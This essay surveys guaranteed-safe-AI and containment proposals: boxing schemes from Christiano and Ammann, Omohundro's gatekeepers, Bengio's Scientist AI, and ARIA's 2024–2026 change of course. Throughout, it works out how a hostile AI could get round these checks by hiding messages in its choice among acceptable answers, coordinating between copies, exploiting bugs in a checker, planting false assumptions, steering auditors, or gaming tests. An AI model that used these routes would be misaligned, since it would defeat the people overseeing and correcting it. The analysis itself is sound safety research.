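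Christiano had already proposed the one-bit channel, the single acceptable message and the fixed reply time. He also recognised that the answer itself might be harmful. If almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity, preventing the genie from choosing the cure would not help.

His scheme has a weakness that Ammann's lacks, because it depends on the genies telling the truth when they say they found nothing. If a genie falsely claims that no proof begins with 0, the search moves on to proofs that begin with 1, and a series of such lies can steer it to a proof containing a message. To prevent this, Christiano proposed that the owner free a genie that succeeded and destroy one that failed, and he assumed that the genies cared about this more than anything else. A commenter replied that genies might sacrifice themselves for a common goal, with each withholding every proof except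 one that would help another genie escape. Christiano later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

Ammann's proposal requires the AI to prove that its solution is the only one. The AI could still lie about having found nothing, but that would leave people without an answer and could not lead them to a different one. The proof replaces an assumption about the AI's motives, as the original claim about untrusted AI had promised. But somebody has to find that proof, whereas Christiano's genies never had to prove that other solutions don't exist.

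Christiano wrote that boxing was not a good idea. He said he studied it because people might someday have no better option and because it was good practice for designing AI that is safe in itself.

### How much work has one right answer

A commenter with some doctoral training in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications, doubted that guaranteed safe AI could handle an AI able to exploit human psychology. He suspected that the proposal meant either not building such an AI or using it only for tasks where people can verify both soundness and uniqueness. If it meant the second, he wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work those tasks would include.

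Nobody in the discussion gave an answer. Omohundro came closest, claiming that an AI that accepts only formal specifications and returns only solutions with proofs is just as able to solve any problem humans want solved. But he asked only for proofs that a solution meets its specification, and he did not mention uniqueness or how much an AI might convey through its choice of solution.

The share of tasks that can be limited to one acceptable answer is probably small, though larger than it first seems. Few tasks start out that way, but people can create a single acceptable answer wherever they can list the options and rank them, as in the tank example. This might work for scheduling trains or running a power station, if somebody can prove that the chosen option is the best. It would not work for writing a report or choosing the next experiment, because nobody can write down a ranking that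 settles which answer is best. Such open-ended work is also where people would most want help from an AI more capable than they are.

Hatfield-Dodds raised a related complaint in a comment collected on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that advocates describe the approach as suited to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that it is feasible, but say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He conceded that these were often different advocates. Requiring uniqueness strengthens his complaint because it excludes many tasks even within the closed domains. Ammann's best reply was that many narrow applications could together have a wide reach, especially if they secured critical infrastructure.

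### How many bits are safe

The commenter who asked for the estimate also asked how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to prove that an AI won't exploit it. In another commenter's interpretation of Ammann's proposal, people would assume that no message shorter than some number of bits, N, can seriously harm a person's mind. If each use of the AI conveys at most one bit, they would be safe as long as they use it fewer than N times.

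This avoids modeling the mind in detail, but it gives people a fixed budget of bits. If the budget is 1,000 bits, an AI that supplies one uniquely correct pump schedule a day can run for about 1,000 days. An AI that chooses from 1,023 acceptable schedules uses up the same budget in 100 days. Replacing the AI with a fresh copy after that doesn't obviously help, because the copy might continue the message where the first one stopped.

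The commenter pointed out that nobody knows a safe value for N, and that different periods would need different values, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 in a year. He suggested using the first few bits to find out how far people could safely raise the limit. It isn't clear how that would work. The AI's answers are trustworthy because it proves them from a formal model, and nobody has a formal model of the mind that could be used to prove 1,000 bits harmless.

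A limit based on psychology also covers only messages to people. A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary computer text, which is enough for a command that downloads and runs a much larger program. A command encoded in a pump schedule would do nothing unless somebody decoded and ran it, but an accomplice outside the box, such as another AI that knows the code, could do both.

The commenter also asked whether the budget applies to each AI or to all of them together. He would allow N bits for each copy only if someone could prove that the copies cannot coordinate without communicating. Identical copies might be able to coordinate this way, because each can work out what the others will do. If a thousand copies each ran a water tank and sent one bit a day, together they could send a 1,000-bit message in a day to anyone who sees all the schedules.

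## What proponents said a guarantee covers, 2025

A box that releases only one verified answer is no safer than the verification behind it. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore also explains what people may conclude when an answer passes verification. She wrote that the approach does not promise "100% safety" or solve all of AI risk. She argued that it deserved serious investment, but did not claim that it would definitely work.

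### Three kinds of proof

Dickson had written that proponents hoped to prove failure rates of zero. Ammann replied that he was offering a false choice between complete certainty and estimates with no guarantee at all. She described three kinds of proof:

- A yes-or-no proof settles whether a statement is true, for example that two parts of a system never run at the same time.
- A sound bound puts a proved limit on a quantity, for example that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting hotter than 15°C.
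- A convergence proof establishes that a calculation would arrive at a correct limit if it ran for long enough.

A yes-or-no proof gives complete certainty about a model of the world, but not about the world itself. Ammann could therefore decline to promise 100 per cent safety without giving up on proofs.

How much risk a dishonest AI can get past the check depends on the kind of proof people demand. If they demand a yes-or-no proof, no plan that passes can break the specification in the model. If they demand a sound bound of 1 per cent on the risk, every plan that passes can carry the full 1 per cent. A convergence proof, like the weakest kind that ARIA's revised thesis accepts, sets no limit on the risk at any particular moment. Ammann acknowledged this, but wrote that the resulting estimate at least becomes steadily more trustworthy as computing power increases. Convergence alone doesn't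 ensure that. An estimate of the risk could drop from 4 per cent to 1 per cent before settling at the true value of 5 per cent, and a dishonest AI would want people to stop the calculation at 1 per cent.

None of these proofs is about the AI that produced the plan. Ammann largely agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model, and wrote that guaranteed safe AI doesn't involve trying to. A certificate for a pump schedule therefore gives no information about what the AI that wrote the schedule would do with internet access.

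### Grids but not chatbots

Ammann thought the approach best suited to domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics. Her examples were electricity grids, supply chains, and research and development. She thought it a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their behaviour. She also ruled out chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

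The town's water demand shows why large numbers make prediction easier. Suppose 1,000 households each draw an average of 6.5 litres in a given hour, with a standard deviation of 10 litres. One household's demand is hard to predict. But if the households decide independently, the town's total averages 6.5 cubic metres with a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so it will almost never leave the range of 4 to 9 cubic metres that the engineers assumed.

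The calculation fails if the households stop deciding independently. An AI that could message them all and ask them to save water between six and seven might cut demand to almost nothing. Whether a domain is suitable therefore depends partly on what the AI can do in it. A domain that is safe to model for a scheduling program may not be safe to model for an AI that can talk to the customers.

This list of domains is narrower than the one from 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues had illustrated the approach with, among other things, a household robot that adapts to the needs of the person it helps and a medical agent that reads diagnostic notes and recommends treatment. They presented some of their examples as ambitious and used a chatbot to show how difficult specifications can be. But the household robot depends on one person's behaviour, which Ammann said the approach handles badly. She didn't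 comment on the earlier examples. She narrowed the claim by limiting the domains, but her point that guarantees are relative to a model only stressed a condition already in the 2024 definition.

She had restricted the approach to AI that cannot discover and exploit new physics by computation alone, and this limit also follows from that condition. The most rigorous world models that Dalrymple and colleagues thought might be feasible rest on the known laws of physics, and they wanted the specification to keep the system within conditions where those laws are known to be accurate. An AI that found an unknown effect within those conditions could cause an outcome that the model rules out, even though every proof about the model would still be valid.

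### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

Everyone agreed that world models contain errors. For an error rate ε of one in a thousand per step and n = 1,000 steps, the lower bound that Dalrymple and colleagues gave, (1 − ε)^n, comes to

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.37,

so a plan with a flawless proof is sure of only a 37 per cent chance of staying safe.

Even this figure depends on an assumption about how the errors are related. The formula holds if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε given that none has happened yet. If people know only that each step's overall chance of error is at most ε, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε. With ε at one in a thousand, that is zero for a thousand steps, because the error could fall at a different step in different histories and every history could contain one.

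A hostile generator creates a larger problem, because its choice of plan can change ε. Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Ammann worked through such a case, but invented numbers can illustrate the scale of the problem. Suppose a million plans pass verification, but ten of them would cause a disaster because the model is wrong about them. A verified plan picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of the ten, and a thousand such picks have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding them all. A hostile generator that can identify the ten could choose one every time, even though all its proofs are valid and the model is as accurate as before.

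The generator does not need to have identified the ten plans in advance. If it can recognise a dangerous plan, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one by checking 300,000 verified plans at random.

An AI needn't be malicious to exploit an error in its model. Suppose a model of an electricity grid overstates how much current an old cable can carry. An AI looking for the cheapest plan will tend to route power through that cable, because the model shows spare capacity there at no extra cost. Dalrymple and colleagues warned of a similar effect in safety specifications. They cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, and concluded that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a strong planner is working against it.

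These proponents were more optimistic about world models. They argued that an AI has to be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but the people checking the AI need a model that is right about every plan it might submit, while the AI has to be right only about the plan it carries out.

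The formula therefore holds against a hostile generator only if ε bounds the chance of error for the worst plan the verifier would accept. Tests and past records mostly measure that chance for typical plans, where it can be thousands of times lower.

### Models that allow for more than can happen

Ammann's answer to inaccurate models was sound overapproximation, which means building a model that allows for everything that can really happen and usually much more. She gave the example of using a model to predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is true whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Such a model is accurate without being exact, and people can often build one without knowing the exact starting conditions.

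For a plan x, let R(x) be everything that could really happen if people carry it out, M(x) everything the model allows, and S the outcomes that the specification accepts. The model is a sound overapproximation if

R(x) is contained in M(x), for every plan x.

The verifier establishes that M(x) is contained in S. It follows that R(x) is too, so the plan is safe in reality. This works against a hostile generator because it holds for every plan. The number of verified plans that the model misjudges falls from ten in a million to none, so the generator has no misjudged plans to find. However, R(x) must include the effects of anything else the AI does in the meantime, so the argument still depends on the box.

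In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model can also give a set of probability distributions for the next step. If engineers know only that a valve sticks between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent of the time, the model includes every rate in that range, and a sound bound has to hold for the worst of them.

More cautious assumptions make the system less useful. In the water-tank example, the engineers assumed that the town always draws at least 4 cubic metres an hour, which is false if a factory closes. They could instead assume only that the draw is never negative. A schedule fixed a day ahead could then include at most 3 hours of pumping instead of 11, because the tank has room for only 40 more cubic metres and the engineers could not count on the town using any water. Those 3 hours of pumping, plus the 60 cubic metres already in the tank, would supply less than 11 hours of high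 demand. Checking each hour's pumping just before it starts, as in ARIA's plans, would recover much of the loss.

Ammann used overapproximation to answer Dickson's argument that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating trillions of cells over years. She replied that this is true only of exact predictions. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she wrote, it is enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair lets the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs to model, which is a lot of chemistry but vastly less than simulating a human body. She accepted that the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

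Her proposal makes the problem much smaller, but it is not obviously sound. Testing pairs works only if viral proteins can't do together what none of them can do alone. The test also covers only infection of people, so a virus that destroys wheat would pass. These gaps might hardly matter for viruses that arise by chance, but a hostile designer would look for them.

Another of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in a simulation. Its engineers could not easily model how a ball meets soft rubber, so they approximated the rubber with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. Ammann noted that nobody had certified a limit on this approximation's error, and suggested monitoring to catch any deviation. Such an approximation can be excellent for ordinary play but badly wrong about a few unusual shots, and an opponent who had studied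 it would play those shots on purpose.

Proving that a model is sound means connecting it to physics. Dalrymple and colleagues defined a sound abstraction by comparing two calculations. For the tank, the first starts from the exact state of the water, pump and pipes, applies the laws of physics for an hour, and then reads off the volume. The second reads off the volume at the start and applies the engineers' simple model for an hour. The model is sound if the results it allows always include the one from physics. They admitted that making this connection for real systems would be immensely complex, and that even perfect physics would leave out necessary facts, such as what human cells contain. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI therefore requires conservative overapproximation only "if feasible". Where it isn't feasible, the guarantee depends on an error rate that a hostile generator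 can make much worse.

### Omohundro's gatekeepers

Omohundro still made the strong claim in 2025, in a comment under Ammann's reply. He agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that proofs about the insides of large language models are impractical. He wanted a gatekeeper to check a proof of each solution instead, so that the model could perform any computation to produce it. He did not think proofs make safety easy, but he repeated the manifesto's argument that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AIs will find and exploit its weaknesses.

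Omohundro said that proofs about the software are enough if an adversary can act only through the digital channels that the designers intended. Against physical attacks, he said, people also need a model of the device and a proof that it withstands a whole class of adversaries, which goes beyond today's common practice.

Keeping the gatekeeper separate from the AI is difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, had noted that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. They cited work on Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attack requires no physical access to the machine, and a software proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not rule it out. A gatekeeper is therefore safer on a computer that runs none of the AI's own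 code.

His claim is most convincing for gatekeepers with very simple specifications. The gatekeeper for his DNA synthesiser needs no model of human biology, because it only has to check that an order is on the biosafety board's list. That specification comes close to the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues put at the top of their scale for world models, which holds in every possible world.

But the list is safe only if the board was right about every entry. If it approved a million sequences and ten are harmful, a hostile AI can order one of the ten, just as it could submit one of the ten misjudged plans. People can at least take their time examining a list, and remove any entry they learn is dangerous.

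Omohundro did not limit the scope as Ammann did. He pointed to DeepSeek's R1 and Microsoft's rStar-Math as signs that even models small enough to run on a phone might soon be able to cause harm. He therefore wanted infrastructure that powerful AI cannot subvert to be installed everywhere. A gatekeeper gives no protection where nobody has installed one, so in his view the guarantee would cover the world only once most machines had gatekeepers.

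### An AI with no stake in its answers

Bengio, who also co-wrote the position paper, tried to make the generator itself trustworthy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals. Dalrymple and colleagues had listed an earlier version of the idea as a central example of guaranteed safe AI.

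Scientist AI has two parts. One proposes theories T to explain the data D and gives each a weight according to Bayes' rule,

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T),

where P(D | T) is how well the theory predicts the data, and P(T) halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The other part, the inference machine, estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories. Suppose the town's recorded demand drops suddenly. The AI might give a 70 per cent weight to a faulty meter and 30 per cent to a factory closure. If today's schedule would never overflow the tank in the first case but would do so 90 per cent of the time in the second, it reports a risk of 27 per cent. It does not settle on the likelier theory and call the schedule safe.

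Bengio and colleagues argued that an AI poses the danger they feared only if it combines intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but it could act only by stating probabilities, and it would keep no memory between questions that it could use to pursue a plan. Each question also has only one correct probability, given the data and the prior, so a perfectly trained system would have no choice of answer to exploit. This resembles Ammann's requirement of a unique solution, but she wanted a proof, while Bengio and colleagues relied on training, which they acknowledged reaches the optimum only approximately in practice.

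Proponents intended Scientist AI partly as a guardrail for other AIs. An untrusted agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action causes harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Bengio, who set up the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI, compared the guardrail in *Introducing LawZero* to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

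A proof checker can be far less intelligent than the AI it checks, but Bengio and colleagues wanted the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, so that the agent couldn't easily outwit it. People would then have to trust a very powerful AI to be honest. Bengio and colleagues also recognised that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. To prevent this, they proposed using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail on the questions and answers, together with laws and treaties.

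In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argued formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training would rarely produce a dangerous system. Their design has two main features. The training data distinguish "somebody wrote X" from "X is true", so the AI learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it. Training also never rewards the AI for the effects its answers have in the world, so it gets no signal about how people responded, which is how an AI trained to please people can learn that flattery works.

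Their central result is a bound:

Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

They group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

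They proved the inequality but only argued that R and C are small. For R, they argued that serious harm would require many wrong judgements that fit together. If a plot succeeds only when the guardrail classifies twenty harmful actions as safe, and each mistake has a one in ten chance, the chance of all twenty is 1 in 10^20. But this assumes the mistakes are independent, and a single systematic error, such as classifying anything that contains a certain phrase as safe, could produce all twenty. Bengio and colleagues replied to a similar worry that such a pattern would be rare at any level of training performance, whatever caused it, and that training could favour it only by accident. This is plausible, but they need experiments to show how large such accidents can be, and they propose some.

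They also state the guarantee relative to a model. A predictor counts as safe or dangerous according to the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities an ideal reasoner would derive from the same data and prior), not according to what is true. They leave open whether the data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. Their argument does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse, questions designed to mislead the AI, or agents built on top of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

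The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, which matters most when the guardrail faces a hostile agent. Suppose Scientist AI is honest but its data lead it to underestimate the danger of ten plans in a million. The agent can search for those ten, just as it could search for errors in a world model written by people. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. For a guardrail, failing to mention a danger is as bad as denying it, unless people treat uncertainty as a reason to reject a plan. The 2025 proposal partly does this by making the threshold stricter when the AI is unsure of its estimate.

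Bengio has since extended the design to produce agents. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, reported that Bengio believes an honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reported that critics doubt the approach is as solid in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late.

### One layer among several

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about guaranteed safe AI, made the most modest claim. In the first issue, *July 2024 Welcome Edition* (Dougherty, 2024), he said he had spent several years telling people that formal verification was not the answer they were looking for. He liked the new proposals because they had a "swiss cheese matter-of-degree mindset". In safety engineering, each layer of protection is like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

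Under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he wrote that the approach supplies some layers of protection, each with gaps, and is not meant to be a complete solution. He added that if other proponents agreed, "guaranteed" was a misnomer, because nobody who hears the word thinks of protection with gaps.

Another commenter disagreed with this reading of Ammann. He thought she meant that this method is one of many the world should use to reduce the risk from AI, not that the method itself has holes. Dougherty answered that anything short of a panacea is Swiss cheese, but he also thought that proofs put the holes in known places. If every component and every connection between components has a guarantee, the remaining errors must lie in the gap between the world and the model or the gap between the world and the specification. He thought the conceptual problems in narrowing the second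 gap far enough were easier than those elsewhere in AI safety.

Knowing where the errors are is useful because people can concentrate their checking there. But a hostile generator would have the same information, and it has other ways to do harm, such as an email that no component handles.

Adding layers also helps less against a generator that searches for plans that will pass. Suppose three independent layers each catch 90 per cent of dangerous plans. Only one dangerous plan in a thousand gets past all three, which is excellent protection against accidents. But if there are a million dangerous plans, about a thousand will pass, and the layers won't stop a generator that can find one of those. Layers work best against such a generator when it cannot test plans against them in private, because people then have a chance to notice each failed attempt.

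Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded by Ammann's reply. In the same discussion, he called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations were feasible. A vacuous overapproximation allows for so many possibilities that no useful plan can pass, as when a model of the pump operator includes everything a person might do. He said runtime monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. He also called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration project. He had attended the workshop where the position paper began and had turned down an offer to co-author it.

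His remark about monitoring is unfair to what Ammann had written. If a guarantee is relative to a model, it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong. But the remark is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", and he and Dougherty largely agreed on that point.

One commenter accepted much of Hatfield-Dodds's criticism but thought AI could soon help people write far more secure software. Hatfield-Dodds said this would be great but was not really an AI safety agenda, though it could be part of one. Someone else replied that software security and AI safety are inseparable, because the leading AI companies could not stop a determined state from stealing their models.

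Another commenter objected to the term "vaporware" because the position paper was less than a year old and the manifesto by Tegmark and Omohundro was about a year and a half old. He said that ARIA and others were funding projects that should serve as tests, and that no proponent he knew of had promised major results in 2024. He added that several proponents planned to do conceptual work first and wait for AI that could write formal specifications and proofs.

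This is a good answer to the charge of missed promises, but it doesn't address whether useful overapproximations are feasible. Engineers already verify aircraft controllers against models of this general kind, so Hatfield-Dodds's claim is too strong if he meant every physical system. For biology and human behaviour, Ammann had sketched a virus test and recommended avoiding problems that depend on individuals.

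## ARIA's change of course, November 2025 to May 2026

ARIA set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for applications to its £18m machine-learning grant, but it never awarded the money. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalled telling ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple said this happened close to the deadline, so ARIA had probably made the decision several weeks before announcing it.

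His reason was the speed of AI progress. Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He had planned to pay a dedicated team to give AI the skills that his workflow needed, but now expected many of those skills to "come online soon by default". ARIA moved the £18m to tools for writing models and checking proofs, which any capable AI could use. His forecast was largely correct for proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

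The change relied on the narrow claim. Because a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it, ARIA could switch to commercial models without losing confidence in the proofs. But ARIA had also planned to use the cancelled laboratory to contain frontier AI. Once the programme relied on other people's models, their owners and users were responsible for confining them. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which makes ARIA's case for its later cybersecurity grants, invites teams to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on".

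Dei Vilkinsons runs HASH, a software company funded to lead the programme's research on how people and AI work together on formal models. Vilkinsons (2026) wrote that fine-tuning frontier models had once seemed necessary for using the programme's tools but no longer did. He added that ARIA had stepped back from machine learning for world modelling, but that HASH would keep investing in it because the question still mattered.

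Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train their AIs. An AI rewarded for passing software tests may learn to cheat. For instance, it might write a pump program that recognises the ten demand patterns in the tests and fails on all others. A proof has to cover every pattern the model allows, so this trick doesn't work on a proof checker. He planned to release the tools as open source to encourage such training. In 2024 he had wanted strict secrecy for the programme's machine-learning work, because success would make misuse easier.

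### From restricting the AI to protecting its targets

Early in 2026, ARIA cancelled a planned round of grants for physical applications, such as electricity grids, and made cybersecurity the main focus instead. ARIA explains on its programme page that these applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. It says rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A safe way to use powerful AI prevents less harm if anyone can get a similar model without the safeguards.

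Ammann took over as programme director that spring, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as an ordinary result of its fixed terms, which typically last three years; Dalrymple had served almost three. In May, Ammann published version 2.0 of the programme thesis, which added a political reason for the change of course. She wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and that the programme would therefore focus on making society more resilient. She referred readers to the November interview for both this reason and the speed of progress, but Dalrymple had discussed only the speed of progress in it.

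He discussed the politics in July 2026 in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 assumed that researchers would develop a safe way to use AI and that everyone with enough computing power would then adopt it. He no longer thought this feasible. One reason was a Reuters report about a Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He thought the effort gave China's leaders too much reason to believe they could win a race. But the report appeared at the end of 2025, probably too late to influence the decision to cancel the grant.

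The broad claim depended on international adoption, as did Omohundro's plan to run all AIs on one proven infrastructure. ARIA's new approach needs international adoption much less, because it protects the things an AI might attack. In November, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. If the proof and its assumptions were correct, the firewall would resist every attacker the proof covers, even if the attacker's owner had not joined any agreement.

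Software also suits this kind of proof better than a water tank does, because engineers design the world that the model has to describe. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, published on 20 May 2026, ARIA defined "pure cyber" operations as those conducted by sending bits through wires. The number of ways to attack a system like that is large but bounded, and people can in principle describe them all. ARIA pointed to HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was ARIA's incoming chief executive at the time of Dalrymple's November interview.

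The labour that proofs required had been the main obstacle. Verifying seL4, the operating system kernel that Tegmark and Omohundro had cited in 2023, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI could reduce that labour, but the call also lists difficulties that faster proof search doesn't remove. A compiler can introduce a flaw into correct source code. Often the only description of a processor's behaviour is hundreds of pages of prose, and two manufacturers may read an ambiguous passage differently. ARIA also excluded phishing and other tricks on people, so the proof would not cover an AI that persuades an operator to switch off the firewall. It excluded badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical leaks of information as well. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

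### How the 2026 thesis describes trust

Ammann wrote that the programme assumes AI agents can help substantially "without needing to be blindly trusted". She added that how much they can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA is therefore monitoring two questions that she listed among the programme's open ones: whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

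This is consistent with the narrow claim, since a sound checker can reject a false proof but can't make an AI supply a true one.

Alignment matters even more for work that no program can check. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 assumptions for a world model, and auditors have time to read 100 of them, chosen at random. If the AI is honest but careless and 50 assumptions are wrong, the auditors have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would warn them to look further. If the AI is hostile and has planted a single false assumption, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Auditors who distrust the AI would therefore have to read all 1,000 assumptions, ten times as many, to be sure of finding it.

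The word "modulo", which mathematicians use to mean "apart from", is a similar qualification. Ammann planned a database to which AI agents could add a theorem only with a proof, so that "any theorem stored is guaranteed true (modulo the proof checker and its axioms)". Dietterich had suggested the same word in 2024, in the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions".

The exception for axioms is large because axioms have no proofs. Suppose one agent enters an axiom that the town never draws less than 4 cubic metres of water an hour, and another enters a record that it drew only 2 in one hour on a public holiday. The two contradict each other, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. An agent could then prove that the tank never overflows, whatever the schedule, and a sound checker would accept the proof. People therefore have to control who can add axioms and check that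 the axioms are consistent.

The exception for the checker could also grow. Dalrymple said in July that the database, called Kolm, would accept theorems that Lean has checked. Carneiro had proposed a second checker for Lean so that a false proof would have to get past both. If Kolm imports theorems from Lean, a false theorem has to get past only one of them. Suppose each system has an independent one in 1,000 chance of containing a bug that a hostile AI can exploit. Requiring both to accept every proof reduces the risk to at most one in a million, while accepting a proof from either raises it to almost one in 500.

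Ammann was clearest about what people still have to understand. As AI does more of the proving, she wrote, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The 2023 manifesto had said at one point that people need to understand only the verifier's code. Ammann wanted tools to help people audit the specs and assumptions as well, by finding counterexamples and hidden assumptions and directing attention where it is most needed. If an AI directs the auditors' attention, it can steer them away from an assumption it has planted. Choosing some of the assumptions to audit at random would limit this risk.

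The audit could be enormous. Dalrymple said that, even with AI's help, it might take "many thousands or hundreds of thousands of human scientists" to turn scientific knowledge about the world's infrastructure into a model people could rely on. He expected that the scientific community as a whole would barely be able to understand the assumptions, and that no human could understand the proofs.

Saxe (2026) argued in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that specifications never perfectly state what people want from their programs. He was writing about software security in general, but the objection also applies to ARIA's plan. Better auditing tools can reveal some of the gaps in a specification, though nobody can prove that none are left.

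### Certificates that an AI learns

For systems too complicated for an exact proof, such as a power grid run by a neural network, Ammann favoured neural certificates. The classic version is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number that keeps falling until the system settles.

The backup controller for the water tank, which runs the pump whenever the volume is below 50 cubic metres, has a simple one. Let the number be the distance between the current volume and the range from 41 to 58:

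- Above 58, the pump is off, and the volume falls by 4 to 9 cubic metres an hour.
- Below 41, the pump is on, and the volume rises by 3 to 8.
- Between 41 and 58, the volume is still in the range an hour later.

The distance therefore shrinks by at least 3 each hour until it reaches zero, and then stays there. This proves that the controller brings the tank to a safe level from any starting volume.

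Nobody could write such a function by hand for a power grid, but an AI can train a second neural network to compute one. People don't have to trust the training, because they can check the result. This is harder than checking an ordinary proof, since the check must establish that the number falls in every possible state, and there may be infinitely many. Ammann wrote that the checker "stays small and trusted", which is realistic if the AI also supplies a proof that the number always falls. Otherwise, people have to trust a more complicated program that analyses the network.

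### What changed between the two theses

| | Dalrymple's thesis, 2024 | Ammann's thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is verified | An AI controller for a physical system, relative to a world model and specification | "AI-produced artifacts", including code, chip designs, scientific models and control systems |
| What is trusted | A formally verified checker, and models and specifications that people audit | "The proof checker and its axioms", and specifications and assumptions that people audit |
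| What contains the generator | A secure environment for the machine-learning work, justified by the risk of misuse, and a roughly human-level limit on AIs that help write models | Nothing stated |
| What the programme hopes to show | That a gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI | Applications that "demonstrate AI-enabled formal methods on consequential systems" |

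The 2026 thesis drops the box, the secure laboratory, the requirement that an answer be unique, and the human-level limit. That limit would have been awkward to keep, because Ammann wrote that AI could already code at superhuman levels in narrow settings. Runtime monitors and backup controllers remain, but they protect the deployed system rather than confine the AI that designed it.

The cancelled grant explains much of this, since the laboratory would have housed the programme's AI. It doesn't explain all of it, because the 2026 plan still uses fleets of AI agents to generate models and proofs in a shared database. The plan doesn't discuss what else those agents could reach from the computers they run on.

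The plan is stricter in one respect than the revised version of Dalrymple's thesis. Dalrymple had accepted estimates that are correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. Ammann doesn't mention such estimates and lists only certificates that people can check.

### Containment as something to build

The May 2026 call includes containment as a product that applicants could build. ARIA offered £20m for security software with machine-checked proofs and gave six examples of suitable targets. In three of them, an AI is a possible attacker.

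One is a proof checker that is itself formally verified. ARIA warned that AI systems trained to find proofs will be under strong pressure to find loopholes in the checker. Dalrymple had said in November that a checker's feedback is much harder to cheat than a test's. That is true, but a bug that is hard to find may still be worth finding if the AI gets millions of attempts.

Another example is software that forces every output of an AI through a fixed series of checks before the output can have any effect. ARIA noted that a proof about such software is limited to a claim that is "structural (every output is checked) rather than semantic ...". A pump schedule with a message hidden in its pattern would pass through all the checks unchanged.

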